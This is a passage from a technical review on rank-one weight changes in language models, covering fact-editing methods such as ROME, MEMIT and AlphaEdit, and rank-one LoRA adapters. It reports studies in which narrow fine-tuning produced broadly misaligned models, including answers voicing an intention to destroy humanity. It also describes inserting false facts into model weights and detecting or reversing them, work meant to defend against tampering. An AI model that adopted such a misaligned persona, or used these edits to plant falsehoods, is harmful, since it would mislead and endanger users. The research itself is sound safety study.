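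These results are more plausibly explained by all three matrices, across many layers, receiving keys that identify the subject, so that a change to any of them can change the answer, than by each fact being stored in all of those places. A successful edit therefore may not show where a fact is stored. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that Mamba and GPT models resemble each other here because both read from left to right, and the end of a name is the first point at which recognising the subject is both possible and useful.

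These experiments strongly support only the sufficiency claim out of the three. A rank-one change to one matrix is usually enough to change a model's answer about a named subject, across many wordings and with little effect on similar subjects. The experiments don't settle the storage claim, because the edits would probably work whether or not it is true. There is evidence against the one-to-one claim, since several facts about one subject share an update direction, and an edit in any of several layers can change the same fact.

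### The reverse statement needs another edit

Edits made with ROME work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" are separate associations in GPT, so changing both takes two edits. When a prompt begins with "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", the model doesn't produce the key for the Space Needle at any token, so the dot product with d stays small and the edit to the first association has almost no effect.

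The same problem arises when a prompt describes the subject without naming it, or uses a different name. In informal tests with GPT-2, changing where "cheese" comes from had no effect on the French word "fromage", but sometimes changed the answers for cheeses such as cheddar or feta. The edit affected words whose keys happened to be similar, rather than every expression for the concept.

This is consistent with the hypothesis if a rule is a mapping from a condition to an output, because the two directions have different conditions. But it means a fact, as people understand it, is more than one rule. A person who learns that the Space Needle is in Paris can immediately name it as a landmark there, whereas a model needs at least one more association to do the same. How many further edits a fact requires, and what happens when they accumulate, are separate questions.

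### Finding and undoing an inserted fact

After a ROME edit, we know that the model stores a fact as one rank-one term, because ROME added that term. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) investigated whether someone could detect and undo such an edit from the edited weights alone, without the original matrix or any information about the prompt. They wanted to protect models against people who insert false information.

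To identify the inserted answer, researchers trained one layer of the model on 600 edited matrices to output the answer inserted in each. For GPT-2 XL, this method identified the right answer for about 99 per cent of new edits, including those with types of fact absent from training. For the most difficult combination of model and editing method, accuracy on unfamiliar types of fact was still about 85 per cent.

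Undoing an edit requires no training. Youssef and colleagues split the edited matrix with the singular value decomposition, which orders its rank-one terms by size, and removed the largest. They expected the inserted fact to be among these, because an edit has to be strong to make the new answer so probable. In GPT-2 XL, the largest term was almost parallel to the inserted update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In GPT-J, the similarity was 0.77, and in Llama 3, a newer model, only 0.20. (These figures compare the input directions, since they use the most similar pair of rows from the two matrices.)

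The table gives results for 310 ROME edits in each model. An edit counts as reversed if the model's next token matches the unedited model's.

| Model | Reversed after removing 1 term | Reversed after removing 15 terms | Inserted answer remaining after removing 15 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87% | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 79% | 2% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 5% | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 32% | 63% | 25% |

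The old answers return because ROME never deletes them. It keeps the original weights and adds a term that changes the output for the subject. Once most of that term is gone, the original weights determine the answer again. When Youssef and colleagues removed 15 terms from edited versions of Llama 3, the models did about as well on six language tests as before, so the removal did not seem to cause general damage.

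In Llama 3, the inserted update had exactly rank one, but no single term of the singular value decomposition matched it well. The update was spread over several of the largest terms, which must be at right angles to one another. Because the decomposition can split a rank-one fact in this way, failure to match a fact learned in training to a single term is weak evidence that the fact is not stored in rank-one form.

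### Removing a fact learned in training

A corresponding test for a fact learned in training would start from the unedited matrix, find the rank-one term that holds "Space Needle to Seattle", and delete it. Removing the largest singular terms is unlikely to work, because that method relies on inserted facts being unusually strong. They are strong because ROME has to make one layer override the rest of the model's contributions, whereas a fact learned in training can build up from small contributions in several layers.

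Youssef and colleagues have some evidence that unedited matrices lack such prominent terms. They removed between 0 and 15 of the largest terms from GPT-J's matrix and had the model continue 100 passages from Wikipedia. With unedited weights, the 16 settings produced an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage, compared with 2.46 for edited weights. For Llama 3, the figures were 1.36 and 1.84. The largest terms of an unedited matrix therefore matter little for most ordinary text. However, the test did not examine particular facts, so some facts could still depend on those terms or on smaller ones.

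Hase and colleagues made GPT-J less likely to state facts it had learned in training, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain. With ROME, they did this by choosing a new value that lowered the probability of the true answer and adding the corresponding rank-one term. The added term suppresses the answer wherever it comes from but leaves in place the weights that originally produced it. This result supports the sufficiency claim for facts learned in training, but it is not the reverse of what Youssef and colleagues did, because Hase and colleagues did not have to find the original fact in the weights. Deleting that fact would require a way to split an unedited matrix into terms that match what the model learned.

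## Related facts and many edits in one model

Tests of models edited with ROME and its successors contradict, to some degree, two predictions of the idea that every fact occupies its own rank-one term. The first is that changing one fact would leave all the others unchanged, even those that logically depend on it. The second is that thousands of edits would add up in one matrix without interfering with one another.

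### Consequences of an edited fact

If Lionel Messi joins a new team, he will probably also play in a new league and live in a new country. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these further changes ripple effects and measures them with RippleEdits, a benchmark built from the public knowledge base Wikidata. It has 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 false changes to random facts and 1,000 false changes to facts about popular subjects, with an average of about 19 to 27 test questions per edit.

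One example edit adds Nicholas Carminowe to the musician Prince's siblings. The table shows four of the six kinds of question asked after such an edit, with the percentage that GPT-2 XL answered correctly. MEND is the hypernetwork described earlier, and MEMIT is the successor to ROME. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that succeeded and questions that the model answered correctly before editing.

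| What the question tests | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that follows by a logical rule | Carminowe's siblings include Prince | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| The new fact combined with a fact about the new object | The profession of Prince's sibling | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| The new fact reached from another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
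| Another fact about the same subject, which should stay the same | Prince's mother | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The other two kinds of question check that Prince's existing siblings remain and that the edit also works for the alias "Prince Roger Nelson". Accuracy on the alias questions was at least 86.8 per cent in every setting. Keys for different names of one subject therefore often lie close enough to the edited direction for the edit to apply, at least when the names resemble each other. Across all six kinds of question, the editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 per cent, depending on the model and the set of facts.

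The last row of the table is the clearest evidence that edits are not self-contained. After a ROME edit, the model kept only 37.6 per cent of the other facts it had known about the subject. This kind of damage is expected, because facts about the same subject have nearly identical keys. But MEND, which uses a different method, did about as badly, so shared keys may not be the whole explanation.

The consequences of an edit also fail to follow for an algebraic reason. To make Carminowe's siblings include Prince, the layer would have to add a different vector at a different key, which takes a second rank-one term. One term could be enough to get the profession of Prince's sibling right, but a later layer would have to look up Carminowe's profession after the edited layer had supplied his identity, and few suitable layers may remain by then.

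The third row is harder to explain because the name "Prince" never appears in the question. The model may produce a key similar to the one for "Prince" when it processes the description of him. Lenient scoring may also have helped, because an answer counts as correct if the right name appears anywhere in up to 20 generated tokens.

### A changed lookup or separately stored consequences

These failures could mean that ROME changes a lookup and not a belief. A person can reason from what they believe, but the edited model often fails to apply the new fact beyond direct questions about it. Cohen and colleagues found good evidence for this reading when they left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On average, this scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME with the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, and more than 10 points higher with the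 larger GPT-NeoX. LLaMA could therefore work out many of the fact's consequences when the fact was in the prompt. This is probably because the prompt names the new object, so the model can compute that object's key and retrieve facts about it in the usual layers.

The model may instead hold the consequences as separate associations, each learned from its own examples. The hypothesis then predicts that the edit will not change them, as with the reverse statements that needed a second ROME edit. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, reports the same limit for that method. A comparison by Cohen and colleagues is also consistent with separate storage. After ROME edits to GPT-J, 53.8 per cent of the logical consequences were correct for random subjects, but only 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Training text mentions popular subjects more often, so the model has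 had more chances to learn each consequence separately. Cohen and colleagues suggest instead that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on each edit.

Both readings can be true, since changing one of several separate associations changes one lookup. But if the associations are stored separately, the model should also keep giving the old answers. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failed answers for each combination of model and method. In LLaMA edited with ROME, only 20.5 per cent of the failures were old answers, while in 45 per cent the model avoided answering and in 34.5 per cent it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text. In GPT-2 XL, 27 per cent were old answers.

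These figures overstate the case against separate storage because some questions concern facts that should not change. For those questions, the old answer is correct, so it cannot appear among the failures. But these make up less than a third of the benchmark, so they probably do not account for all the other errors. Many consequences seem to have changed without becoming correct, which separate storage alone does not explain.

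Newer work has not settled the matter. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used the benchmark and 100 edits about popular subjects to compare diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked words, with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which write from left to right. The diffusion models scored within or above the range of the other two. But the benchmark scores only edits that worked, and the number of these ranged from 18 to 99 across conditions, so the averages cover different facts and do not support a firm comparison.

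Whether an edit to one fact changes another may depend more on their similarity inside the network than on their logical relation. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) assumes that unwanted ripple effects come mainly from correlations between internal representations. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) examines a related measure, the similarity between the gradients for two facts. For one matrix and one token, the gradients are outer products, g₁k₁ᵀ and g₂k₂ᵀ, and their inner product is (g₁·g₂)(k₁·k₂). This product is large only if the keys overlap and the two facts require similar changes in the output. A fact and its logical consequence need not meet either condition.

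### Sudden collapse and gradual forgetting

Sequential editing means making one edit after another to the same model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that models edited this way with ROME forget gradually at first, until a single later edit makes them collapse. A collapsed model can no longer recall earlier edits, perform other language tasks or take in new edits, and in some cases it only repeats one word.

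*Rebuilding ROME* traced the sudden collapse to a programming problem, the mismatched keys described earlier, which made some updates orders of magnitude larger than normal. After 5,000 sequential CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the model preferred the new answer on 62.4 per cent of edited prompts and 59.1 per cent of paraphrases with the original code, and on 97.9 and 96.2 per cent with the corrected code. This removes what had looked like strong evidence against storing many rank-one edits in one matrix.

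Even with the corrected code, the model gradually forgot facts about similar subjects. It gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one on 80.6 per cent of prompts about these facts when each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, but on only 59.5 per cent after 5,000 edits in sequence. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent. The average difference in probability between the two answers fell from 26 percentage points to 0.2, so the model had almost stopped distinguishing them.

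*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reports that consistent keys kept models stable, but that most of the edits that had previously caused collapse now failed. For those subjects, the key without any preceding text differed greatly from the average key used in the edit. Adding one of the editing prefixes to the test prompts raised success on those prompts to 100 per cent in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but success on paraphrases was only 16.9 and 32.9 per cent respectively. For these facts, the cases of one rule do not share a direction that a single average key can capture.

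### MEMIT and edits in batches

Sequential ROME edits all use the same C, so later edits take no account of the keys of earlier ones. MEMIT instead handles many new facts together. Let K₀ contain a sample of old keys, K₁ the keys of the new facts, and R the differences between the desired and current outputs for K₁. As Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, write it, the basic update is

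Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

With one new fact, this update still points along C⁻¹k∗, but it falls slightly short of the desired output because the new fact is now a term in the total error instead of a strict requirement. With many facts, the K₁K₁ᵀ term accounts for overlaps among the new keys.

MEMIT also divides the required change among several layers. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J and takes about nine hours to make 10,000 edits. According to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, the method handles about 100 times as many edits as other approaches. Mixing two kinds of fact in one batch gave results close to the average for the two kinds separately, so the variety of facts did not seem to affect how well the method scaled.

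This shows that thousands of associations can coexist after editing, but it only weakly supports the idea of one term per fact. MEMIT writes each fact into six of GPT-J's matrices and calculates the edits for a batch together. When *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* applied up to 2,000 MEMIT edits in sequence, the phase of gradual forgetting lasted much longer than with ROME. Recall of facts about similar subjects still declined steadily, and some edits failed before any collapse.

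### Writing where stored keys have little weight

AlphaEdit tries to prevent interference by restricting the directions an update can use. It estimates K₀K₀ᵀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and finds the directions in which the keys K₀ have almost no component. A matrix P then projects each update onto those directions. If the keys have exactly zero component there, ΔPK₀ = 0, so the edit cannot change the layer's output for them. An additional term in the calculation limits interference with earlier edits.

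For example, suppose the sampled keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the key to edit is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The projection sets the first two entries to zero, and scaling the result gives the update direction d = (0, 0, 1.25). Its dot product is 1 with the edited key and 0 with both sampled keys. However, a key missing from the sample, such as (0, 0.6, 0.8), would also have a dot product of 1 with d and would receive the whole change. AlphaEdit is a stricter version of the correction by C⁻¹ and has the same weakness when the sample is incomplete.

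Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The columns below use the same scores as the earlier tests. The first two measure preference for the new answer, and the third measures preference for the old one.

| Model and method | Edited prompts (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Similar subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), no edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3, ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
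| Llama 3, MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J, no edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 57.5 | 54.2 | 52.1 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit clearly did best, but the comparison probably understates what ROME can do. ROME scored 57.5 per cent on GPT-J, which is close to what *Rebuilding ROME* obtained with the faulty code and far below the 97.9 per cent it obtained with the corrected code after more than twice as many edits.

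AlphaEdit's protection is also incomplete. In Llama 3, the score on facts about similar subjects fell from 89.5 per cent to 67.9. One reason is that keys vary at least a little in almost every direction, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures that variation, is below 0.01. Another is that the test facts may have keys unlike those in the sample.

The number of unused directions is also limited. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), Suresh and Hariharan confirmed the main scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, success on the edited prompts was between 48 and 50 per cent in all four models they tested, about the rate expected from guessing. They suggest that the edits may have filled the available space. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J had returned to 97.8 per cent and Llama 3 to 69.4 per cent, while GPT-2 XL and the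 smaller Llama 3.2 had not recovered. Filling a fixed space does not explain a recovery, and they leave open whether GPT-J's was real or an artefact of the evaluation.

They also found damage that these scores miss. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 after 10,000 edits. Models wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, although it is unclear whether the editing or a remaining fault in the published code caused this.

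The method worked on Qwen2.5 but not on Gemma 2, where success on edited prompts was only 45.3 per cent. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is an extra normalisation step in Gemma 2, which rescales the layer's output so that an update no longer adds to it linearly. If so, the method failed because it treats the layer as linear, not because the keys were poorly separated.

### How far the keys of different facts overlap

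How much one edit leaks to another fact depends on their keys. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extend ROME's formula to a sequence of edits. After n edits, the layer's output for another key kⱼ has changed by

p(k₁, kⱼ)δ₁ + p(k₂, kⱼ)δ₂ + … + p(kₙ, kⱼ)δₙ,

where δᵢ is the change that edit i makes to the output for its own key, and

p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ.

The coefficient p is the fraction of edit i that leaks to kⱼ. It is zero only if the two keys are orthogonal after whitening. If it is zero for every pair, the edits add up without interference. The formula is exact when all the edits change one matrix, because a layer's output cannot affect the keys entering it. With MEMIT it is only approximate, because an edit to one layer changes the keys that later layers receive.

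Hu and colleagues measured p for all pairs of 128 facts in 11 models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some pairs with substantial overlap. For the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the writer Vladimir Bukovsky, p was above 0.95 in the first layer of four models, and 1.00 in GPT-J. An edit there that makes Mayakovsky a native speaker of French does the same to Bukovsky. In GPT-J's first layer, p was also 1.00 for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". The two subjects in such a pair act almost as one key at that layer, so no change of any rank to the matrix can separate them.

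Whitening alone produces much of the concentration near zero, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a sign that models tend to store facts orthogonally. If the facts' keys are typical of the sample used to estimate C, two keys typically overlap by about 1/√N, where N is the number of entries in a key, whatever the network has learned. For GPT-2 XL, whose keys have 6,400 entries, this is about 0.0125. The pairs with large overlaps are more informative, because whitening has failed to separate them.

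They also conclude that larger models have less overlap, which is supported by the values lying closer to zero in those models. Their main measure, kurtosis, is less suitable because it describes how peaked a distribution is and how heavy its tails are, and it would stay the same if every overlap were halved.

Overlap explains gradual forgetting better than it explains collapse. Hu and colleagues set out to explain why edited models fail after dozens or hundreds of edits, but *Rebuilding ROME* found that the editing code caused sudden failures of this kind.

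### Representation shattering

Overlap can also be useful, because it may be how a network infers unstated facts. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied this in an artificial world with 2,048 entities arranged in three circular orders. In each order, eight relations link each entity to its neighbours up to four places away in either direction. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these relations, so they knew every fact the model should have learned and how the facts fitted together.

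The model recalled between 93.7 and 99.4 per cent of the facts, depending on the order. It did equally well on relations that had appeared in training only as part of longer chains, which it could infer from their opposites. For example, if B is one place clockwise from A, then A is one place anticlockwise from B. Its internal representations of the entities formed a ring that matched the circular order. So in this world the model did not need to store a separate association for every consequence. This weakens the second reading of the ripple-effect results but does not refute it for language models, where a statement and its reverse often behave as separate associations.

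Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to replace correct facts with false ones. When the new answer was one place from the old one, average accuracy on facts in an order that the edit was meant to preserve fell by about 2 percentage points. At two places it fell by 67 points, and at three or four by about 75. The edits also distorted the ring, an effect the researchers call representation shattering. Their measure of distortion, based on the distances between all pairs of entities, rose more than tenfold from one-place to two-place edits.

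Even edits that corrected a mistake reduced average recall by about 22 points. Across these edits, distortion accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in lost accuracy. This suggests that the distortion causes the loss, but the same disturbance could cause both, and Nishi and colleagues do not claim to have proved a causal link.

The damage is probably smaller in language models, where a single ROME edit leaves most facts about similar subjects intact. The two-layer network has little storage capacity, and its three circular orders all involve the same entities. Nishi and colleagues found milder damage in Llama 3 when they used MEMIT to make 36 false changes to the order of the months. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more distorted the ring of months became and the lower the model scored on a reasoning test.

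Nishi and colleagues attribute the fragility to facts that share parts of the network. Hu and colleagues' formula suggests a more specific explanation, at least for the direct effect on the edited layer. When different false answers replace the same fact, the edited key stays the same, and so does its overlap with other keys. Only δ, the required change in output, grows with distance. The damage is the product of overlap and δ, so a large edit doesn't harm keys that are orthogonal to the edited one after whitening, but even a small edit harms keys that overlap with it strongly.

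Edits can accumulate safely only while the keys stay nearly orthogonal after correction by C. With a typical overlap of 0.0125 and leaks in random directions, the total change to an unrelated fact grows with the square root of the number of edits. It reaches about 13 per cent of the size of one deliberate edit after 100 edits, and about 88 per cent after 5,000. If the leaks all push the output in the same direction, 80 edits change it by as much as one deliberate edit. How close the keys come to being orthogonal depends mainly on how the earlier layers represent the facts.

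## Behaviours trained into a rank-one weight change

Fine-tuning tests the hypothesis differently from editing. In ROME, a formula sets the input direction that the weight change responds to, and the researcher chooses the fact to rewrite. In fine-tuning, the researcher supplies examples and limits the rank of the change, and gradient descent finds the change itself. The resulting behaviour can be much broader than one fact. For example, the model may give harmful advice on any subject or solve problems step by step. When the behaviour is this broad, it is unclear whether the small change contains it or only activates something the model could already do.

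### One vector to read and one to write

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W and trains two small matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. In the form given by Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, the layer computes

h = (W + (α/r)BA)x,

where r is the rank and α a fixed scaling factor. At rank one, B is a single column and A a single row. In the notation used for edits, the adapter adds αΛ(d·x) to the layer's output. It reads one number from the hidden state, or whatever vector enters the matrix, and writes Λ in proportion to that number. Since training adjusts d as well as Λ, it can search all rank-one matrices and not just one rank-one subspace.

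If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for Λ is αg(d·x) and the gradient for d is α(Λ·g)x. Each example therefore moves d along its own input. Without the adapter, the outer products from different examples would add up to a high-rank change, but the adapter limits the change to rank one. Training does not apply the correction C⁻¹, which keeps an edit from affecting other inputs. The change stays specific only if the training examples include other inputs on which its effect would increase the loss, and a narrow dataset has few of those.

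The phrase "rank-1 LoRA" can mean an adapter on one matrix, which is a single rank-one term, or an adapter on every matrix in the model. In a 64-layer model with seven matrices per layer, adapting every matrix gives 448 rank-one terms, each with its own d and Λ. These terms can add different vectors at different depths, and the output of later adapters can depend on what earlier ones added. Only an experiment with a single adapter directly tests whether one rank-one change is enough to produce a behaviour.

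Bozoukov and colleagues trained models to behave in a certain way, such as writing insecure code, and then asked them to describe their own behaviour, though no training example described it. The single rank-one adapter changed the second feed-forward matrix of one layer, the kind of matrix that ROME edits. With this adapter, the model trained on insecure code described itself correctly in 85 per cent of answers, compared with 82 per cent with rank-32 adapters in all layers. On a task about risky choices, both scored 100 per cent. In two versions of a word game, the single adapter scored 66 and 56 per cent, and the rank-32 adapters scored 72 and 68. The single-adapter figures are for the best layer in each case, so they may slightly overstate its performance.

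### Emergent misalignment from one adapter

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, report that roughly 20 per cent of GPT-4o's responses were misaligned, ranging from misogyny to an intention to destroy humanity. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect after training on incorrect advice, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

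*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reduced the weight change to a single rank-one adapter and reported a sharp transition during training between aligned and misaligned behaviour. Rao, Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model, and a dataset of risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another language model score the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment but above 50 for coherence.

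The single adapter again produced broad misalignment, which supports the claim that one adapter is sufficient for this behaviour. The transition did not replicate in the same way. The adapter's direction turned sharply at about step 200, but the behaviour changed at a different time, and the direction made no comparable turn in later phases of training.

Rao and colleagues also found that an apparent change in values could depend on answer length. Training on about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the model's misalignment, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. A rank-one change that separates two datasets may therefore respond partly to features unrelated to the intended rule.

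Several experiments tested the learned direction by adding it to a model's activations or removing it. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) reported that models fine-tuned in different ways represent misalignment along similar directions, which researchers can use to strengthen or suppress the behaviour. The online post *emergent misalignment on a budget* extracted vectors from single-layer adapters and added them to an unmodified Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, but the vectors reproduced only part of the adapters' effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) produced broad misalignment by adding a vector without changing any weights. In one model, adding the vector at layers 24 and 25 had almost no effect, so the result depends on how later layers process it.

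Training on risky financial advice does not specify what a model should say about unrelated subjects, so most of the content of its answers on those subjects must come from weights that the adapter did not change.

### Broad misalignment falls as rank rises

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64. They also estimated a "persona direction", the difference between the model's average activity on misaligned and aligned responses. The last column below gives the cosine similarity between this direction and the change in activity caused by training.

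| Adapter rank | Misaligned, all responses | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code | Similarity to persona direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | 0.17 |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | – |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 0.11 |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 0.05 |

Higher rank made the model less misaligned. In a separate comparison, changing all the weights left only 0.3 per cent of responses misaligned and moved the activity slightly away from the persona direction (similarity −0.10).

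Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little freedom to build a dedicated circuit for writing insecure code. Training instead activates a misaligned persona that the model already has and that happens to help with the task. A higher-rank adapter can build such a circuit, so it relies less on the persona.

There is some evidence that the direction existed before the weight change was trained. A classifier could detect it in the base model, before instruction tuning, with an AUC of about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shifting activations along it also reduced the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. But the slope for secure code was −0.37, so most of this reduction was not specific to insecure code.

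Blocking the direction during training is a better test. When the researchers did this with rank-32 adapters, 2.0 per cent of coherent prose was misaligned, compared with 5.1 per cent when they blocked a random direction. The model still learned to write insecure code, at a rate of 8.0 per cent with the existing direction blocked and 10.4 per cent with a random one blocked. Broad misalignment therefore depended on the existing direction much more than the narrow skill did, as expected under the recruitment account, but each condition had only one training run.

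The evidence that higher rank builds a dedicated circuit is weaker. The rate of insecure code did not rise steadily with rank, and it was the same at rank 32 as at rank 1 even though misalignment had halved. Each rank had only one training run. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, misalignment was about 2 per cent or less at every rank. The adapters changed every linear layer, so a "rank-one" adapter here consists of hundreds of rank-one terms, and the experiment provides little evidence about how much a single term can store.

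A behaviour that can be trained into a single rank-one term may still spread over many terms when training is unrestricted. Turner and colleagues' experiments show that a single rank-one adapter is enough to cause broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt instead trained all the weights on bad medical advice, after which about 22 per cent of responses were misaligned. They then kept only the largest R rank-one terms of each matrix's weight change. Misalignment returned gradually as R increased, so the training had spread the behaviour over many terms.

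Removing the medical model's own persona direction from its activations in the most sensitive layers reduced misalignment from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent, while removing a random direction had little effect. About half the misalignment therefore did not depend on that direction in those layers. Directions estimated from different harmful datasets overlapped only partly, so a single direction is unlikely to control all misalignment.

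### Reasoning with hundreds of rank-one terms

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, applied rank-one adapters to all 448 matrices of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained the adapters on 1,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and compared the result with training all the weights on the same kind of data.

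| Test | Before training | Rank-one adapters | All weights trained | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The adapters have less than 0.03 per cent as many parameters as the model, so the improvement takes only a small weight change. This does not show that reasoning is one rule in one rank-one subspace. When Ward and colleagues switched off one adapter at a time, those in layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects on the model's output, particularly those in the feed-forward parts. Removing all the feed-forward adapters severely reduced performance. With only the attention adapters removed, the model still did better than the original.

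Each adapter computes a single number at each token, so it is easy to find the text that activates it most. One adapter responded consistently to the word "Wait", which often marks the point where the model reconsiders its answer. Another responded to single-letter variables in mathematics. But an automated review classified only 22 per cent of the adapters as having one clear meaning, about the same share as for ordinary neurons. The figure was 62 per cent for the features that a sparse autoencoder found in the combined activity of all 448 adapters, so the units with a clear meaning were often patterns across several adapters.

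Ward and colleagues could not show that the individual directions caused the behaviour each seemed to represent. Adding them to the model's activity had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times their normal size, and the model then tended to backtrack, for example by writing "Wait". An adapter that responds to a word may detect it without causing the reasoning that follows.

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), adding trained vectors to the model's activations achieved much of the improvement in mathematics that came from full fine-tuning, and LoRA closed most of the remaining gap. The paper presents this as evidence that the models already had the ability to solve the problems, assuming that an added vector can only amplify existing features. The experiment does not test that assumption, and the trained numbers in a vector could in principle carry new information.

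### How much an adapter can hold

Adapters can store new information. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained them on random 64-token sequences, each containing 704 bits of information. The frozen model cannot have stored a random sequence beforehand, so any better-than-chance prediction of it must come from the adapter.

In a small model with 2.2 million parameters, rank-one adapters on all the main matrices stored 2.39 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.40 for rank-16 adapters and 3.95 when all the weights were trained. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, rank-one adapters with a total of 550,000 parameters stored 2.53 bits per parameter, or about 1.4 million bits, the content of nearly 2,000 sequences. The number of bits per parameter was still rising when training stopped. Feed-forward adapters stored considerably more than attention adapters of the same size.

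These figures describe many adapters working together. A single adapter on the matrix that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL would have 6,400 + 1,600 = 8,000 trainable numbers. At two bits per number, the adapter could store 16,000 bits, enough for about 1,600 facts with 1,000 possible answers each. Its real capacity is probably lower, because it always writes a multiple of the same vector, and the frozen layers after it would have to turn different multiples into different answers.

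Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 to memorise invented telephone numbers and false statements from CounterFact. They used between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens of new information and two models with about eight billion parameters each. At any fixed rank, accuracy fell as they added facts, and it fell sooner at lower ranks.

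Back and colleagues found that the amount stored per parameter peaked at low ranks, while Tan and colleagues found that it rose from rank 1 to rank 16. Back and colleagues measured how much an adapter could learn before accuracy fell below a threshold, whereas Tan and colleagues also counted partial memorisation and often trained for much longer. Both results show that a low-rank adapter can store facts, but not that each fact gets its own rank-one term. With 64,000 tokens of telephone numbers, several small adapters did better than one large adapter with the same total number of parameters, provided that the right one was always active. Part of each rule's condition then lies outside the weights, in whatever selects the adapter.

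Capacity alone cannot show what the reasoning adapters learned. They have nearly 10 million parameters, which could store about 2.5 megabytes at two bits each. That is enough for a good deal of new information, but most of the improvement could still have come from abilities the model already had.

### Storing a rule or switching it on

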